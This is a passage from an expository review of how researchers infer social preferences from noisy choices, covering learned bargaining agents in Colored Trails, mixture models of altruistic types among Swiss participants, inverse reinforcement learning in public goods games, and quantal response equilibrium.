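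In another game, the proposer would score 45 and the responder 170 without a deal. The program, as proposer, suggested a trade that would change these scores to 70 and 150, so the responder would lose 20 points and the program would gain 25. She accepted. The training data contained only one case of someone accepting a trade like this, yet the program proposed four in the evaluation, and the responders accepted all of them. Neither Nash program could have made these offers, because both rule out trades that leave the responder worse off.

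### What the comparison supports

The Nash equilibrium program assumes selfish utility and strict choice, while the learned model assumes social utility and noisy choice. The experiment included no program with selfish utility and noisy choice, or with social utility and strict choice, so the totals cannot show how much social utility and noisy choice each contributed.

Noise alone could explain much of the Nash equilibrium program's failure. Its offers often left the responder with only a small gain, and a noisy chooser is least predictable when the gain is small. Responders refused 8 of its 21 offers (38 percent). Even purely selfish responders could refuse that often under the logit rule, which requires only that they accept a gain more often than they refuse it. The refusal of 155 is also consistent with noise, because a selfish but noisy responder would refuse a gain of 5 points more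 often than a gain of 20, whatever the proposer received.

The favours are better evidence for social preferences. A selfish responder who follows the logit rule accepts a loss less than half the time, so the chance of accepting all four such offers is below one in sixteen. This is suggestive, but four answers are a very small sample.

The sample is small in other ways as well. The lead over people is 440 points, worth little more than four goal bonuses, so a few games could have reversed it. All 84 responses or missing offers in the evaluation involved the same ten people. The 192 training games came from 32 people, who each answered about six times, but the algorithm treats every answer as if it came from a new person. It can even assign one person's answers to different types. Gal and colleagues acknowledged this and planned to require that all of a person's answers come from one type.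 Until that is done, two types may be no more than a flexible way to fit a curve. (Later studies with repeated choices give better evidence about types.)

The training data also contained only offers that people had chosen to make, and people rarely make offers that others refuse. Responders refused a human proposer's offer only once in the 21 evaluation games. If the rate was similar in training, the program had about nine refusals to learn the two-type model's nine parameters (eight weights and one share) from.

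### What the weights mean

With a single type, the algorithm learned weights of 7.00 for individual benefit, 5.42 for aggregate utility, 0.40 for advantage of outcome and 4.00 for advantage of trade. The 2004 paper describes a person with these weights as highly competitive, caring only about her own outcome and willing to hurt the other player to do better. In 2010, Gal and colleagues described a responder with the same weights as caring about both players' outcomes but also liking to do better than the proposer.

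Both descriptions are possible because the features overlap. Let *d* be the responder's gain and *s* the proposer's. Individual benefit is *d*, aggregate utility is *d* + *s*, and advantage of trade is *d* − *s*. Therefore

aggregate utility + advantage of trade = 2 × individual benefit

For any number *k*, we can add 2*k* to the weight on individual benefit and subtract *k* from each of the other two weights without changing the utility of any offer. If we ignore the rescaling, the following three people behave identically.

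| | Individual benefit | Aggregate utility | Advantage of outcome | Advantage of trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 7.00 | 5.42 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| *k* = 4 | 15.00 | 1.42 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| *k* = −3.5 | 0.00 | 8.92 | 0.40 | 7.50 |

In the middle row, she looks selfish, with a little concern for the group. The bottom row seems to describe someone who cares about the group and about doing better than others, but not about her own gain.

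Rescaling complicates this slightly. Each feature has its own range and midpoint, so the three weights trade off in proportion to the ranges, and trading them off adds the same constant to every offer's utility. The model has no constant term of its own, so this constant can affect the fit. Nothing else in the data could favour one row over another, and the constant reflects the range of offers that happened to come up, not anybody's motives. More data of the same kind would therefore not make the psychological interpretation more reliable. The learned weights also depend partly on their starting values, because the gradient can trade them off only through the constant.

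The responder's choices depend on the total weight she places on each player's gain. If all the features had the same range, the published weights would amount to 16.8 on her own gain and 1.0 on the proposer's, which would indicate mild goodwill. But if the range of aggregate utility were a quarter wider than that of the other features, the weight on the proposer's gain would be slightly negative. The paper doesn't give the ranges, so we cannot tell whether this responder is slightly kind or slightly spiteful.

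The program in the evaluation used two types:

| Share | Individual benefit | Aggregate utility | Advantage of outcome | Advantage of trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 3.00 | 5.13 | 4.61 | 0.46 |
| 0.63 | 3.13 | 4.95 | 0.47 | 3.30 |

Gal and colleagues call both types partially altruistic. They also tried three types, but the third received almost no share. The two types behave differently because they put different weights on advantage of outcome, the only feature that depends on who was ahead before the trade. In the favour that took the players from 45 and 170 to 70 and 150, again ignoring the rescaling, a player of the smaller type gains 369 units of utility from advantage of outcome and loses 55 through the other three features, so she agrees. A player of the larger type refuses. The model seems to have learned that some people who will still finish far ahead are willing to give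 something up, but through a feature meant to capture the wish to do better than the other player.

This becomes a problem when an observer uses the weights to say what people want. It doesn't make the predictions worse, so a program that only has to choose good offers can use any row of the earlier table.

### Choosing among several offers

The responder in these games has two options, but the proposer has dozens. Gal and Pfeffer tried to predict which offer a human proposer would make. They used the logit rule for several options, again with a mixture of types.

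The study compared two ways of learning the weights. One algorithm treats each possible offer as a separate yes-or-no decision by the proposer. The other pairs the offer he made with each offer he passed over and applies the sigmoid to the difference in their utilities.

The study tested both models on 169 real games, each with about 30 possible offers. The table shows the probability each model typically gave to the offer the person made. Random guessing would give 3.18 percent.

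| Number of types | Each offer judged separately | Offers compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45% | 4.83% |
| 2 | 3.44% | 5.91% |
| 3 | 3.41% | 6.09% |

Judging offers separately is barely better than guessing, because it ignores the alternatives. A trade that gains the proposer 40 points is an obvious choice if the others gain him 10, but a poor one if they gain him 80. Even when offers were compared in pairs, the model's top prediction was the actual offer only 8 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. Some of this error is unavoidable when many offers are almost equally good. In 1,000 simulated games, even the model that generated the choices picked the right offer only 22 percent of the time, and the pairwise algorithm did equally well.

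The overlap between the features is worse in this setting. Advantage of outcome and advantage of trade differ by the responder's no-deal lead, which is the same for every offer in a game. The logit rule depends only on differences between options, so this lead cancels out. The four features therefore contain only two independent pieces of information, which are the gains to each player.

Later Colored Trails models used exactly these two payoff features. In *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) found that adding measures of fairness did not improve the predictions. They found it useful to count how many different exchanges of chips led to the same pair of gains, since a proposer may be more likely to find an outcome that he can reach in many ways.

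### Preferences and beliefs

A proposer's offer depends on what he wants and on what he thinks the responder will accept. In the 2004 study, proposers often offered more than was needed to get responders to accept. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, list three possible reasons: the proposers liked being generous, wrongly expected refusals, or wanted to avoid risk. To separate the first two, Ficici and Pfeffer built a model that multiplies the proposer's utility for an offer by the probability he assigns to its acceptance, then applies the logit rule to the result.

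They proved that, within one type of proposer, no two sets of parameters produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. When an offer is so attractive that the responder would certainly accept, the expected utility is just the proposer's utility, which rises in a straight line whose slope gives his own weights. His beliefs can then be worked out from how expected utility falls away from this line for less attractive offers. The proof needs offers of unlimited size, which no real game provides, but it shows that preferences and beliefs are not redundant in the way the four features of 2004 are.

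The researchers fitted the model to 536 offers made by 69 people in a version of the game where the responder might also have an offer from somebody else.

| Assumption about the proposer's beliefs | Typical probability given to the actual offer |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.67% |
| Responders have the same preferences as he does | 1.11% |
| He does not think about the responder | 1.20% |
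| His beliefs are correct | 1.68% |
| His beliefs may be wrong, and differ between types | 1.71% |

People clearly took the responder into account and did not assume that she was like themselves. It is less certain whether their beliefs were slightly wrong, since the gain from allowing for such errors was small (*p* = 0.07). Wrong beliefs therefore seem unlikely to explain very generous offers in this game, though the players and rules differ from those of 2004.

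### New people and new settings

Gal and colleagues expected their learned model to apply immediately to other games where the same social preferences matter, but later studies give reasons for caution.

The way choices are presented affects how people bargain. In an experiment from the 2010 article, Gal and colleagues gave 16 people Colored Trails boards and another 16 the same choices as a table of payoffs. Proposers with the board asked for an average gain of 82 points for themselves and offered 48 to the responder. Proposers with the table asked for 98 and offered 36. The selfish equilibrium offer was made 57 times with the table and 13 times with the board. Showing the payoffs alongside the board made no significant difference. A utility function over payoffs cannot explain the gap between the board and the table, because the payoffs were the same in both.

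Weights from single games also transfer imperfectly to repeated ones. Gal and Pfeffer, in *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation*, studied ten people who played several rounds with the same partner and took turns proposing. Weights learned from one-shot games gave the actual choices a lower likelihood than any model trained on repeated play did. Adding a term for rewarding or punishing past behaviour, or one for how the partner would react later, improved the fit. But the one-shot weights still predicted 68 percent of responses correctly, compared with 66 to 72 percent for the retrained models.

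A more serious problem appears when a program uses a learned model to find its best offer. In Ficici and Pfeffer's three-player experiment, two proposers compete, and the responder may accept one offer or neither. The researchers trained their models on one group of people and tested six programs on 59 others. Some programs imitated human proposers by making the offer that a person was most likely to make, according to the model. Others, like the 2004 program, made the offer with the highest expected gain for themselves. The table compares the best program of each kind with people, over 45 starting positions.

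| Proposer | Offers accepted | Proposer's total gain | Responder's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Program that imitates people | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Program that maximises its own gain | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

(The counts are fractions because the researchers averaged the results when several proposers made the same offer.)

These two programs modelled the other players in the same way and differed only in the utility function they used to choose an offer. The selfish one gained more from each deal, about 103 points against 67, but made too few deals. Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that the responder model did not generalise well to new people and overestimated how likely they were to accept aggressive offers. A program that searches for the most profitable offer will tend to choose offers whose chances the model overestimates. The imitating program avoided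 these offers because people seldom make them. Ficici and Pfeffer chose starting positions on which the programs would behave differently, so the gap is probably larger than in ordinary games.

One remedy is to collect answers to offers that people would not normally make. Peled, Gal and Kraus (2011) did this in *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, using a two-round version of Colored Trails. Players could first reveal their private goals, and a responder who refused an offer could make a counter-offer. The training data included 170 games in which people played against a program that made random offers. The model kept the sigmoid but added a constant term, and it replaced the overlapping payoff features with the responder's gain and the difference between the two players' gains. The learned weight was positive for the responder's gain and negative for how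 much more the proposer gained.

This study, with 228 students, was much larger than the one in 2004, and the learned model again did best. As the first proposer, the program gained an average of 111 points, compared with 87 for people. In the second round, responders accepted 87 percent of its offers but only 14 percent of those made by people. It succeeded by offering responders more than human proposers did while asking about as much for itself. People mostly refused the offers of an equilibrium program, which in the last round offered them an average of 25 points and asked for 215. However, the students received course credit whatever they scored, so refusing a bad offer had no consequences for them outside the game. Peled and colleagues compared their program with people and with equilibrium play, but they did not test a version without the social terms or one without the noise.

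## Differences between people that can look like noise

Gal and colleagues sorted responders into two types because they expected people to want different things. An observer can still fit one utility function to everybody, but some of the differences between people then look like noise.

Suppose two responders, Anna and Beth, each receive offers of 4, 3 and 2 dollars out of 10, ten times each. Anna cares only about money and accepts every offer. Beth's envy parameter is three times her weight on money, so she refuses every offer. Neither contradicts herself. But if the observer pools their sixty answers, each offer has ten acceptances and ten refusals. The logit rule reproduces these rates exactly with *w* = *a* = 0, which gives every offer a utility of 0 and a one-half chance of acceptance. The observer concludes that people value neither money nor fairness and answer at random. Adding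 more Annas and Beths in equal numbers would make the observer more confident in this conclusion.

A proposer who relied on the pooled model would expect every offer to succeed half the time. He would therefore offer 1 dollar, keeping 9 if it was accepted, and expect to earn 4.50 on average. He would earn exactly that, because Anna accepts and Beth refuses, so he would have no sign that the model was wrong. Yet an equal split would earn him 5 dollars every time, because Beth would have nobody to envy and would accept it too. If he could tell the two women apart, he would average 7 dollars.

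### Why one answer per person is not enough

The observer can separate Anna from Beth only because each answered many times. If sixty people had answered once each and half had accepted, the group might be thirty people like Anna and thirty like Beth, or sixty people tossing coins, and asking more people once each would not show which.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this problem for rankings of language models. Users compare two models' answers, and the ranking is meant to reflect the users' average utility. One comparison per user reveals only how often each model wins, and the model that wins more often can have the lower average utility. Suppose three quarters of users prefer model A by 0.2, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and the rest prefer model B by the full 1. B's average utility is then higher by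 0.1. But with a sensitivity of 5, the first group picks A 73 percent of the time and the second almost always picks B, so A wins 55 percent of comparisons. A would also win 55 percent if everybody preferred it by 0.04.

Repeating the same comparison with each user solves the problem. One method is to estimate each user's utilities and average them, but the estimates are biased when each user gives few answers. If the gap in average utility between two models is half as large, this method can need four times as many repeats. Aiyer and Shao found methods that need only a fixed number of extra repeats, and proved that no method can do fundamentally better. They assume that the observer knows the sensitivity, that it is the same for everyone, and that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if users remember their earlier answers. Real data sets often lack the repeats. By January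 2024, the comparison site LM Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### One average person, a few types, or everyone separately

The simplest model describes one average person. It needs the least data, because an observer can fit it to a single answer from each of many people, but it treats every difference between people as error.

At the other extreme, the observer estimates a separate utility function for each person. This requires asking people dozens of well-chosen questions each. With fewer questions, chance responses can distort the estimates. Someone who accepts 4 dollars all ten times appears to have unlimited sensitivity, although her true acceptance rate may be 95 percent.

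Fitting a mixture model requires enough answers from each person to show her type, and enough people to include several of the rarest type. The observer must also choose the number of types. Mixtures are also harder to identify. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), some results for mixtures guarantee a unique solution only outside a set of exceptional cases.

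Hierarchical models are a compromise between sorting people into types and fitting each person separately. Each person has her own parameters, but the observer assumes that they come from a common distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates that distribution from everybody's answers. A person's estimate stays close to the population average if her answers are few or erratic, and moves towards what her own answers imply if they are many and consistent. This pull towards the average, called shrinkage, reduces the number of answers needed from each person. But a single bell curve fits a population of Annas and Beths badly, because it places most people between the two types, where there is nobody.

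### Three types among Swiss students

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) compared all of these levels except the hierarchical one on the same data. In February 2010, students in Zurich made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. The price of raising or lowering the partner's payoff varied between choices. In two thirds of the choices, the students had to suppose that the partner had first done something kind or unkind. Three months later, 174 of them came back and made the same choices again.

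The researchers dropped 14 students who switched back and forth several times as the price rose and whose estimated sensitivity was close to zero. The comparison therefore leaves out the people whose choices were hardest to explain, but including them barely changes the results for the average person or the three types.

The utility function has the Charness–Rabin form, with two further parameters that raise or lower the weight on the partner's payoff after a kind or unkind act. Choices follow the logit rule.

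When the researchers fitted this model to all 160 remaining students at once, they estimated that the average student would pay 33 cents to raise the partner's payoff by a dollar when ahead, and about 10 cents when behind. This pooled model predicts almost exactly the share of students who pay to help. But up to 20 percent of the students paid to make the partner poorer, and the model can explain those choices only as mistakes, because the average student it describes never wants to do that.

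The researchers then fitted a mixture model. For each type, it multiplies together the probabilities of all the choices a student made. This requires all her choices to come from the same type, which the 2004 negotiation model did not. Weak evidence adds up quickly as a result. If ten choices each favour one of two equally common types by three to two, together they favour it by about 58 to one. After 117 choices, the model assigned almost every student to one type with near certainty.

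| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | Pays 86 cents to raise the partner's payoff by a dollar | Pays 19 cents to raise it |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | Pays 15 cents to raise it | Pays 7 cents to raise it |
| Behindness-averse | about 10% | Pays nothing significant either way | Pays to lower it by a dollar (published figure: 78 cents) |

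The figure of 78 cents appears to be a mistake. When behind, this type puts a weight of −0.437 on the partner's payoff and therefore 1.437 on her own. Taking a dollar from the partner is worth 0.437 to her, and each dollar she spends costs her 1.437, so she should pay at most 0.437/1.437, or about 30 cents. Dividing by 1 − 0.437 instead of 1.437 gives 78 cents.

No purely selfish type emerged, although earlier studies had classed roughly half of their participants as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that many of those people were moderate altruists. Someone who will pay 15 cents but not 30 to give another person a dollar looks selfish in any experiment where giving the dollar always costs at least 30 cents.

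Pooling also made the students look noisier than they were. In the first session, the pooled sensitivity was 0.016 per point (100 points were worth one Swiss franc), while the median of the individual estimates was 0.035. If two options differ by 50 points in utility, a student would choose the worse one 31 percent of the time at the pooled sensitivity and 15 percent of the time at the individual median. Part of this gap probably comes from overfitting, since some students' choices look consistent by chance, which raises their individual estimates. But the three-type model, which has far less room to overfit, also explains the choices better than the pooled one. It typically gives a student's actual choice a probability of 80 percent, compared with 75 percent for the pooled model.

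The researchers chose three types because the students could be classified most clearly, relative to the improvement in fit, with that number. With two types, the behindness-averse students were placed in a group that was altruistic on average. With four, the moderate altruists split into two groups whose preferences changed between the sessions.

After three months, 76 percent of the students were still in the same type, compared with about 41 percent if the labels had been shuffled at random. The altruistic types were more stable than the behindness-averse type, in which only 9 of the 19 students stayed. The types' shares and most of their weights did not change significantly, but their sensitivities did, rising from 0.032 to 0.049 among the moderate altruists. So the students made fewer errors the second time, while their preferences stayed much the same. This is some evidence that the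 model separates preferences from noise.

### Predicting the same students in new games

In the second session, the students also played ten trust games. The first player could either take 600 points for each of them or trust the student, who then had 1,200 points. The student could keep them all, leaving the first player with nothing, or give up some points so that the first player got 900. The number she had to give up ranged from 0 to 900, depending on the game. In two further games, she could give up points to reward or punish the other player's earlier choice. The researchers predicted her behaviour from the utility functions they had estimated from the 117 choices.

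| Basis of the prediction | Variation explained in trust games | Variation explained in reward and punishment games |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, ability and demographics only | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus the types' preferences (12 parameters) | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| The same, plus individual preferences (640 parameters) | 34.3% | 25.1% |
| The same, plus types and individuals together | 37.4% | 30.2% |

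Adding the individual estimates to the types improves the predictions a little, so the estimates contain some real information. On their own, they predict slightly worse than the types, probably because they also contain more error.

Comparing 12 parameters with 640 somewhat understates the information the type model needs. Its predictions also require knowing each student's type, which the researchers inferred from that student's 117 choices. For someone new, a program has only the shares of the types to go on until it has observed several of that person's choices.

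The type model also made some systematic errors. It predicted that behindness-averse students, who put no positive weight on anyone else's payoff, would repay trust only by mistake. They repaid it about as often as the moderate altruists did, mostly when it was cheap or moderately expensive. The model also predicted that they would punish the other player whatever he did, but they punished significantly only after an unkind move. Both altruistic types also punished after unkind moves, though the model predicted that they never would.

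In the model, all this behaviour is noise, but its regularity suggests that the utility function leaves something out. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that the new games made kind and hostile intentions more obvious than the original choices had. However, the evidence on the behindness-averse type is limited because the second session included only 16 people of that type.

### The same question in a broader population

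In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) examined whether a few types are also enough to describe people outside a university. They studied 1,731 people who were broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Each person made twelve choices, each among seven ways of dividing money with a stranger. In some, the person could pay to raise the stranger's payoff, and in others to lower it.

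They sorted people with a Bayesian nonparametric method, which requires no assumption about utility functions or errors. Each person's twelve answers place her at one point in a space with twelve dimensions. The algorithm begins with a single cluster centred on the average person, then repeats two steps until nobody changes cluster:

1. Assign each person to the nearest centre, but start a new cluster at anyone who is further than a set limit from every centre.
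2. Move each centre to the average of its members.

The researchers choose the limit, and a smaller limit produces more clusters. They settled on three clusters because adding a second and a third brought people much closer to the centres of their clusters, while adding a fourth brought them hardly any closer.

The participants formed four data sets, since 467 of them took part in both 2017 and 2020. Inequality-averse people, who paid to equalise payoffs in either direction, were the largest cluster in all four (45 to 54 percent). Altruists, who paid to help but not to harm, made up 30 to 42 percent, and mostly selfish people 10 to 24 percent. With only two clusters, the algorithm grouped nearly all the selfish people with the inequality-averse in one data set and with the altruists in another. A model with too few types therefore pools people who have different preferences, as in the example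 of Anna and Beth.

Fehr and colleagues then estimated utility functions from the twelve decisions and predicted what people would choose when every option left them ahead or every option left them behind. Random guessing would be right 14 percent of the time.

| Model | Correct predictions across the four data sets |
|---|---|
| One average person | 49–65% |
| Three types | 67–73% |
| One utility function per person | 68–70% |
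| Gradient-boosted trees (a machine-learning method without a utility function) | 28–33% |

Even with the shrinkage provided by a hierarchical model, the individual estimates did no better overall than three types. The machine-learning method reproduced at least 97 percent of the choices it had learned from, but the new decisions were of a different kind. Someone who dislikes inequality picks the middle option when that is the equal split. When she is ahead under every option, she picks the one at the end of the range that narrows her lead most. Learning only to copy her earlier choices gives a program no basis for predicting this change.

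The two Swiss studies agree that three types predict about as well as individual estimates, but they disagree about what the types are. The student study found neither an inequality-averse type nor a selfish one. Students may differ from other people, and they also faced different options. They could never choose an equal split, while each of the twelve decisions in the later study included one. The types therefore summarise how a particular group answered a particular set of questions, and the underlying differences may be continuous. (People who predict others' choices seem to think of them on a continuous scale, as Stanley and colleagues found.)

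### People who switch between cooperating and defecting

All these models give each person one fixed utility function. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider people whose utility function might change from one round of a game to the next.

They studied public goods games. In each round, every player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot and share it equally, so that a contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor more than she gets back. Researchers have often sorted players into types such as free riders, who contribute nothing, and conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. The earlier studies that Hausladen and colleagues list also had a remainder of between 18.5 and 32 percent, which they labelled "confused", "various"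 or "others", or treated as random trembles. (Researchers still dispute how much of the cooperation in these games is itself confusion.)

The new study pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The researchers first grouped players whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the rises and falls came in different rounds. This produced six clusters for each game length. They then used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that gives each cluster two reward functions, which they call intentions. A player acts on one intention in each round and has some probability of switching to the other between rounds. They called the intention associated with high contributions cooperative and the other defecting.

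Free riders and steady cooperators mostly kept to one intention. In some other clusters, players changed intention in 39 to 48 percent of rounds, and their current intention was almost no help in predicting the next. Hausladen and colleagues call these 628 players (21.4 percent of the sample) switchers, and interpret their behaviour as continual experimentation with strategies rather than noise.

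### Preference, strategy or noise

These players may switch because their preferences change between rounds. They may want the same thing throughout and vary their contributions strategically, to test or influence the others. Or they may be contributing at random, which seems the simplest explanation at present.

A player who tossed a coin each round to decide whether to contribute a lot or a little would switch half the time, and her current choice would not help predict her next. The study identifies switchers by almost exactly these properties, so its definition cannot exclude coin tossers. The switchers are also a loose group. On a scale where 1 means that people fit their own cluster far better than any other, switchers in the ten-round games average 0.00, compared with 0.47 for free riders.

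The case for a second intention is mixed. Adding it improved predictions of held-out data more than adding a third or fourth did. But it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, on which lower scores are better, by 75. Hausladen and colleagues support their choice of two intentions by noting that further ones would have raised the score even more, but a single intention scores best on this criterion. In their appendix, they attribute the model's poor fit for the switchers to "decision noise". Poor fit alone doesn't prove that the behaviour is random, though, because in the ten-round games the model fitted another cluster even worse, and that cluster's contributions declined gradually.

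Switchers were less common in longer games, making up 41, 34, 10 and 0 percent of players as the games went from 7 to 30 rounds. The researchers suggest that people explore at first and then settle down. But the games came from different experiments and differed in more than length. The seven-round games had groups of 10 to 100 people, for instance, and some twenty-round games let players punish each other. Even if experience is the cause, people who begin by choosing at random and gradually learn the game would produce the same decline.

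Whether a switcher has two reward functions or chooses at random may not matter much to someone who only has to play with her. Hausladen and colleagues advise patience, because a switcher who defects will often cooperate again soon, and so will someone who chooses at random. The difference matters to an observer who wants to know what the switcher values, because two reward functions inferred from random choices would not describe what she wants.

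The most direct test is to run the same procedure on simulated players who choose by coin toss. If it finds switchers among them, finding switchers among real players is not evidence that their intentions change.

Another test of the two-intention model is to predict each person's later rounds from her earlier ones. The model would have to predict them better than a simpler one in which each person has a fixed chance of contributing a lot. At the estimated switching rates, even an observer who knew a player's current intention for certain would guess the next intention correctly only 52 to 61 percent of the time.

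If players switch to influence others, their switching should depend on what the others do and stop when the others are computers whose contributions never change. The evidence for this is weak so far, because the correlation between a player's contributions and her group's was only 0.14 for switchers, compared with 0.41 for everyone else. A player who is just exploring need not respond closely to the others.

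If switching is a lasting trait, the same people should switch again months later, just as most of the Zurich students kept their type. If people switch before their choices settle, switching should also appear in the first seven rounds of the thirty-round games. Researchers could check this in the existing data.

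## Games in which each player must anticipate the other

The players who switched between high and low contributions may have been trying to influence the rest of their group. To find out, an observer would need to know how they expected the others to react. In most games, a player's beliefs about the others are a third unknown, besides her utility function and her choice rule.

A proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game may have a guilt parameter of 0.6, or he may care only about money and fear that a lower offer would be refused. An observer could not tell which is true even after seeing him make the same offer a hundred times.

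Asking proposers what they expect helps show whether they make generous offers out of fear of refusal. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, combined the ultimatum choices of a large representative sample of Dutch people with proposers' stated probabilities that offers would be accepted. If a proposer thinks a low offer would almost certainly be accepted and still offers half, fear of refusal is a poor explanation. Bellemare and colleagues estimated that people's dislike of receiving less than the other player grows with the gap, but less than proportionally.

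Most experiments do not ask players what they expect the others to do, so researchers often assume that each player's beliefs about the others are correct. Nash equilibrium makes this assumption for players who never err, and quantal response equilibrium extends it to players who sometimes do.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses noisily and has correct beliefs about the probabilities of the others' choices. In the usual version, each player applies the logit rule to the expected utility of each action. Those expected utilities depend on the other players' probabilities, which depend in turn on this player's. An equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that stays the same when we put it into every player's rule.

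Suppose one child hides in the attic or the cellar, and another searches one of the two. The seeker wins 4 dollars for finding the hider in the attic and 1 dollar for finding her in the cellar. The hider wins 1 dollar if the seeker looks in the wrong place. Both care only about money. Let *p* be the probability that the seeker searches the attic and *q* the probability that the hider is there.

- Searching the attic is worth 4*q* to him, and searching the cellar is worth 1 − *q*.
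- Hiding in the attic is worth 1 − *p* to her, and hiding in the cellar is worth *p*.

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player makes the other indifferent between the two places. The seeker is indifferent if 4*q* = 1 − *q*, so the hider chooses the attic with probability *q* = 0.2. The hider is indifferent if the seeker searches the attic with probability *p* = 0.5. The seeker searches both places equally often, although the attic prize is four times as large, because the hider usually avoids the attic.

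The equations for the quantal response equilibrium are

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4*q* − (1 − *q*))))

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ((1 − *p*) − *p*)))

We can solve them by trying values in turn. With λ = 1, if the seeker expects her to use the attic half the time, he searches it 82 percent of the time. If she foresees this, she hides there 35 percent of the time, and his best noisy reply is to search it 68 percent of the time. After a few more rounds the values settle at *p* = 0.72 and *q* = 0.39.

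| Sensitivity | Seeker searches the attic | Hider uses the attic |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| λ = 1 | 72% | 39% |
| λ = 3 | 68% | 25% |
| λ = 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

As λ grows, the players approach the Nash equilibrium, though the seeker does not approach it steadily. He searches the attic 57 percent of the time both at λ = 10 and at about λ = 0.2. An observer who knows the prizes can tell these cases apart only by looking at the hider, who uses the attic 21 percent of the time at λ = 10 and 49 percent at about λ = 0.2.

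### Separating fairness from noise in bargaining

Goeree and Holt (2000) used this kind of equilibrium in *Asymmetric Inequality Aversion and Noisy Behavior in Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games* to analyse a two-stage experiment. The first player offers a division of some money. If the second player refuses, the sum shrinks and she makes a final offer on what remains. A selfish second player can keep nearly all of the remainder, so a selfish first player should offer her that amount at the start, and his offers should rise one for one with the remainder.

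A preference for fairness weakens the link between offers and remainders, because someone who likes equal shares offers about half regardless of the remainder. Random choice also weakens it, so a flat relationship doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

Goeree and Holt solved this by giving each player a fixed payment on top of whatever the bargaining produced. They chose the payments so that the offer needed to equalise final earnings fell as the remainder rose. The invented amounts below show how this works when the players start by dividing 10 dollars.

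| Left after a refusal | Fixed payment to first player | Fixed payment to second player | Selfish offer | Equalising offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Selfish players ignore the fixed payments, which they keep whatever happens. If they also choose noisily, the upward link should weaken and may vanish, but it should not turn downward. It did turn downward in the experiment, which is strong evidence that fairness affected the offers.

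Goeree and Holt fitted a model with parameters for envy, guilt and noise (logit error), and all three were statistically significant. The fitted model also reproduces the downward link. This is more direct evidence for combining social utility with noisy choice than the 2004 negotiation study, because the two explanations lead to different predictions in this design. It doesn't settle why the first players made equalising offers. They may have wanted equal earnings themselves, or expected the second player to refuse anything else. The model separates these motives only by assuming that their expectations were correct.

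A study of Zimbabwean villages depends even more on that assumption. Kohler (2013), in *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe*, reanalysed ultimatum games that Barr had run in 1999 with 117 pairs of villagers. Some lived in traditional villages and others in villages that the government had created for land reform, where most neighbours had been strangers at first. Proposers in resettled villages offered 45 percent of the money on average, compared with 41 percent in traditional villages.

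Barr's results were consistent with resettled villagers being more cautious in dealings with their neighbours. Kohler fitted a quantal response equilibrium in which players dislike inequality, and estimated that the resettled villagers cared significantly more about fairness. Overall, the two groups were about equally sensitive to differences in utility. (An earlier analysis, *Inequality Aversion and Stochastic Decision-making*, had also found less decision error among the resettled.)

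Responders refused only nine offers in the whole experiment, so most of the evidence comes from the offers, and a generous offer could reflect either kindness or caution. If resettled proposers overestimated the risk of refusal, a model that assumes correct beliefs would probably count some of their caution as fairness. Within the three regions, the differences that were significant in the model were not significant in the raw behaviour, and vice versa. Kohler treats this as a sign of what the model adds, but it also means the conclusions about each region depend heavily on the model being right.

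### Inferring payoffs from exact equilibrium

Goeree and Holt knew how much money each outcome paid and had to estimate only a few parameters. In a harder problem, called inverse game theory, the observer sees how people play but does not know what the outcomes are worth to them.

Suppose an observer watches the hiding game, assumes an exact Nash equilibrium, and sees *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2. The hider's rate, *q*, must make the seeker indifferent, so the observer concludes that the seeker values finding her in the attic four times as much as finding her in the cellar. The observer thus learns about the seeker's payoffs from the hider's behaviour, but learns only their ratio. The useless solution from the single-person methods also applies here, because if each player values all outcomes equally, any behaviour is an equilibrium.

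The method can also go badly wrong if the players are noisy. At λ = 1, the observer would see *p* = 0.72 and *q* = 0.39 and, reading these as a Nash equilibrium, infer that the attic prize is only 1.6 times the cellar prize. To explain the seeker's preference for the attic, the observer would also have to suppose that the hider values escaping there 2.6 times as much as escaping in the cellar, although she wins 1 dollar either way.

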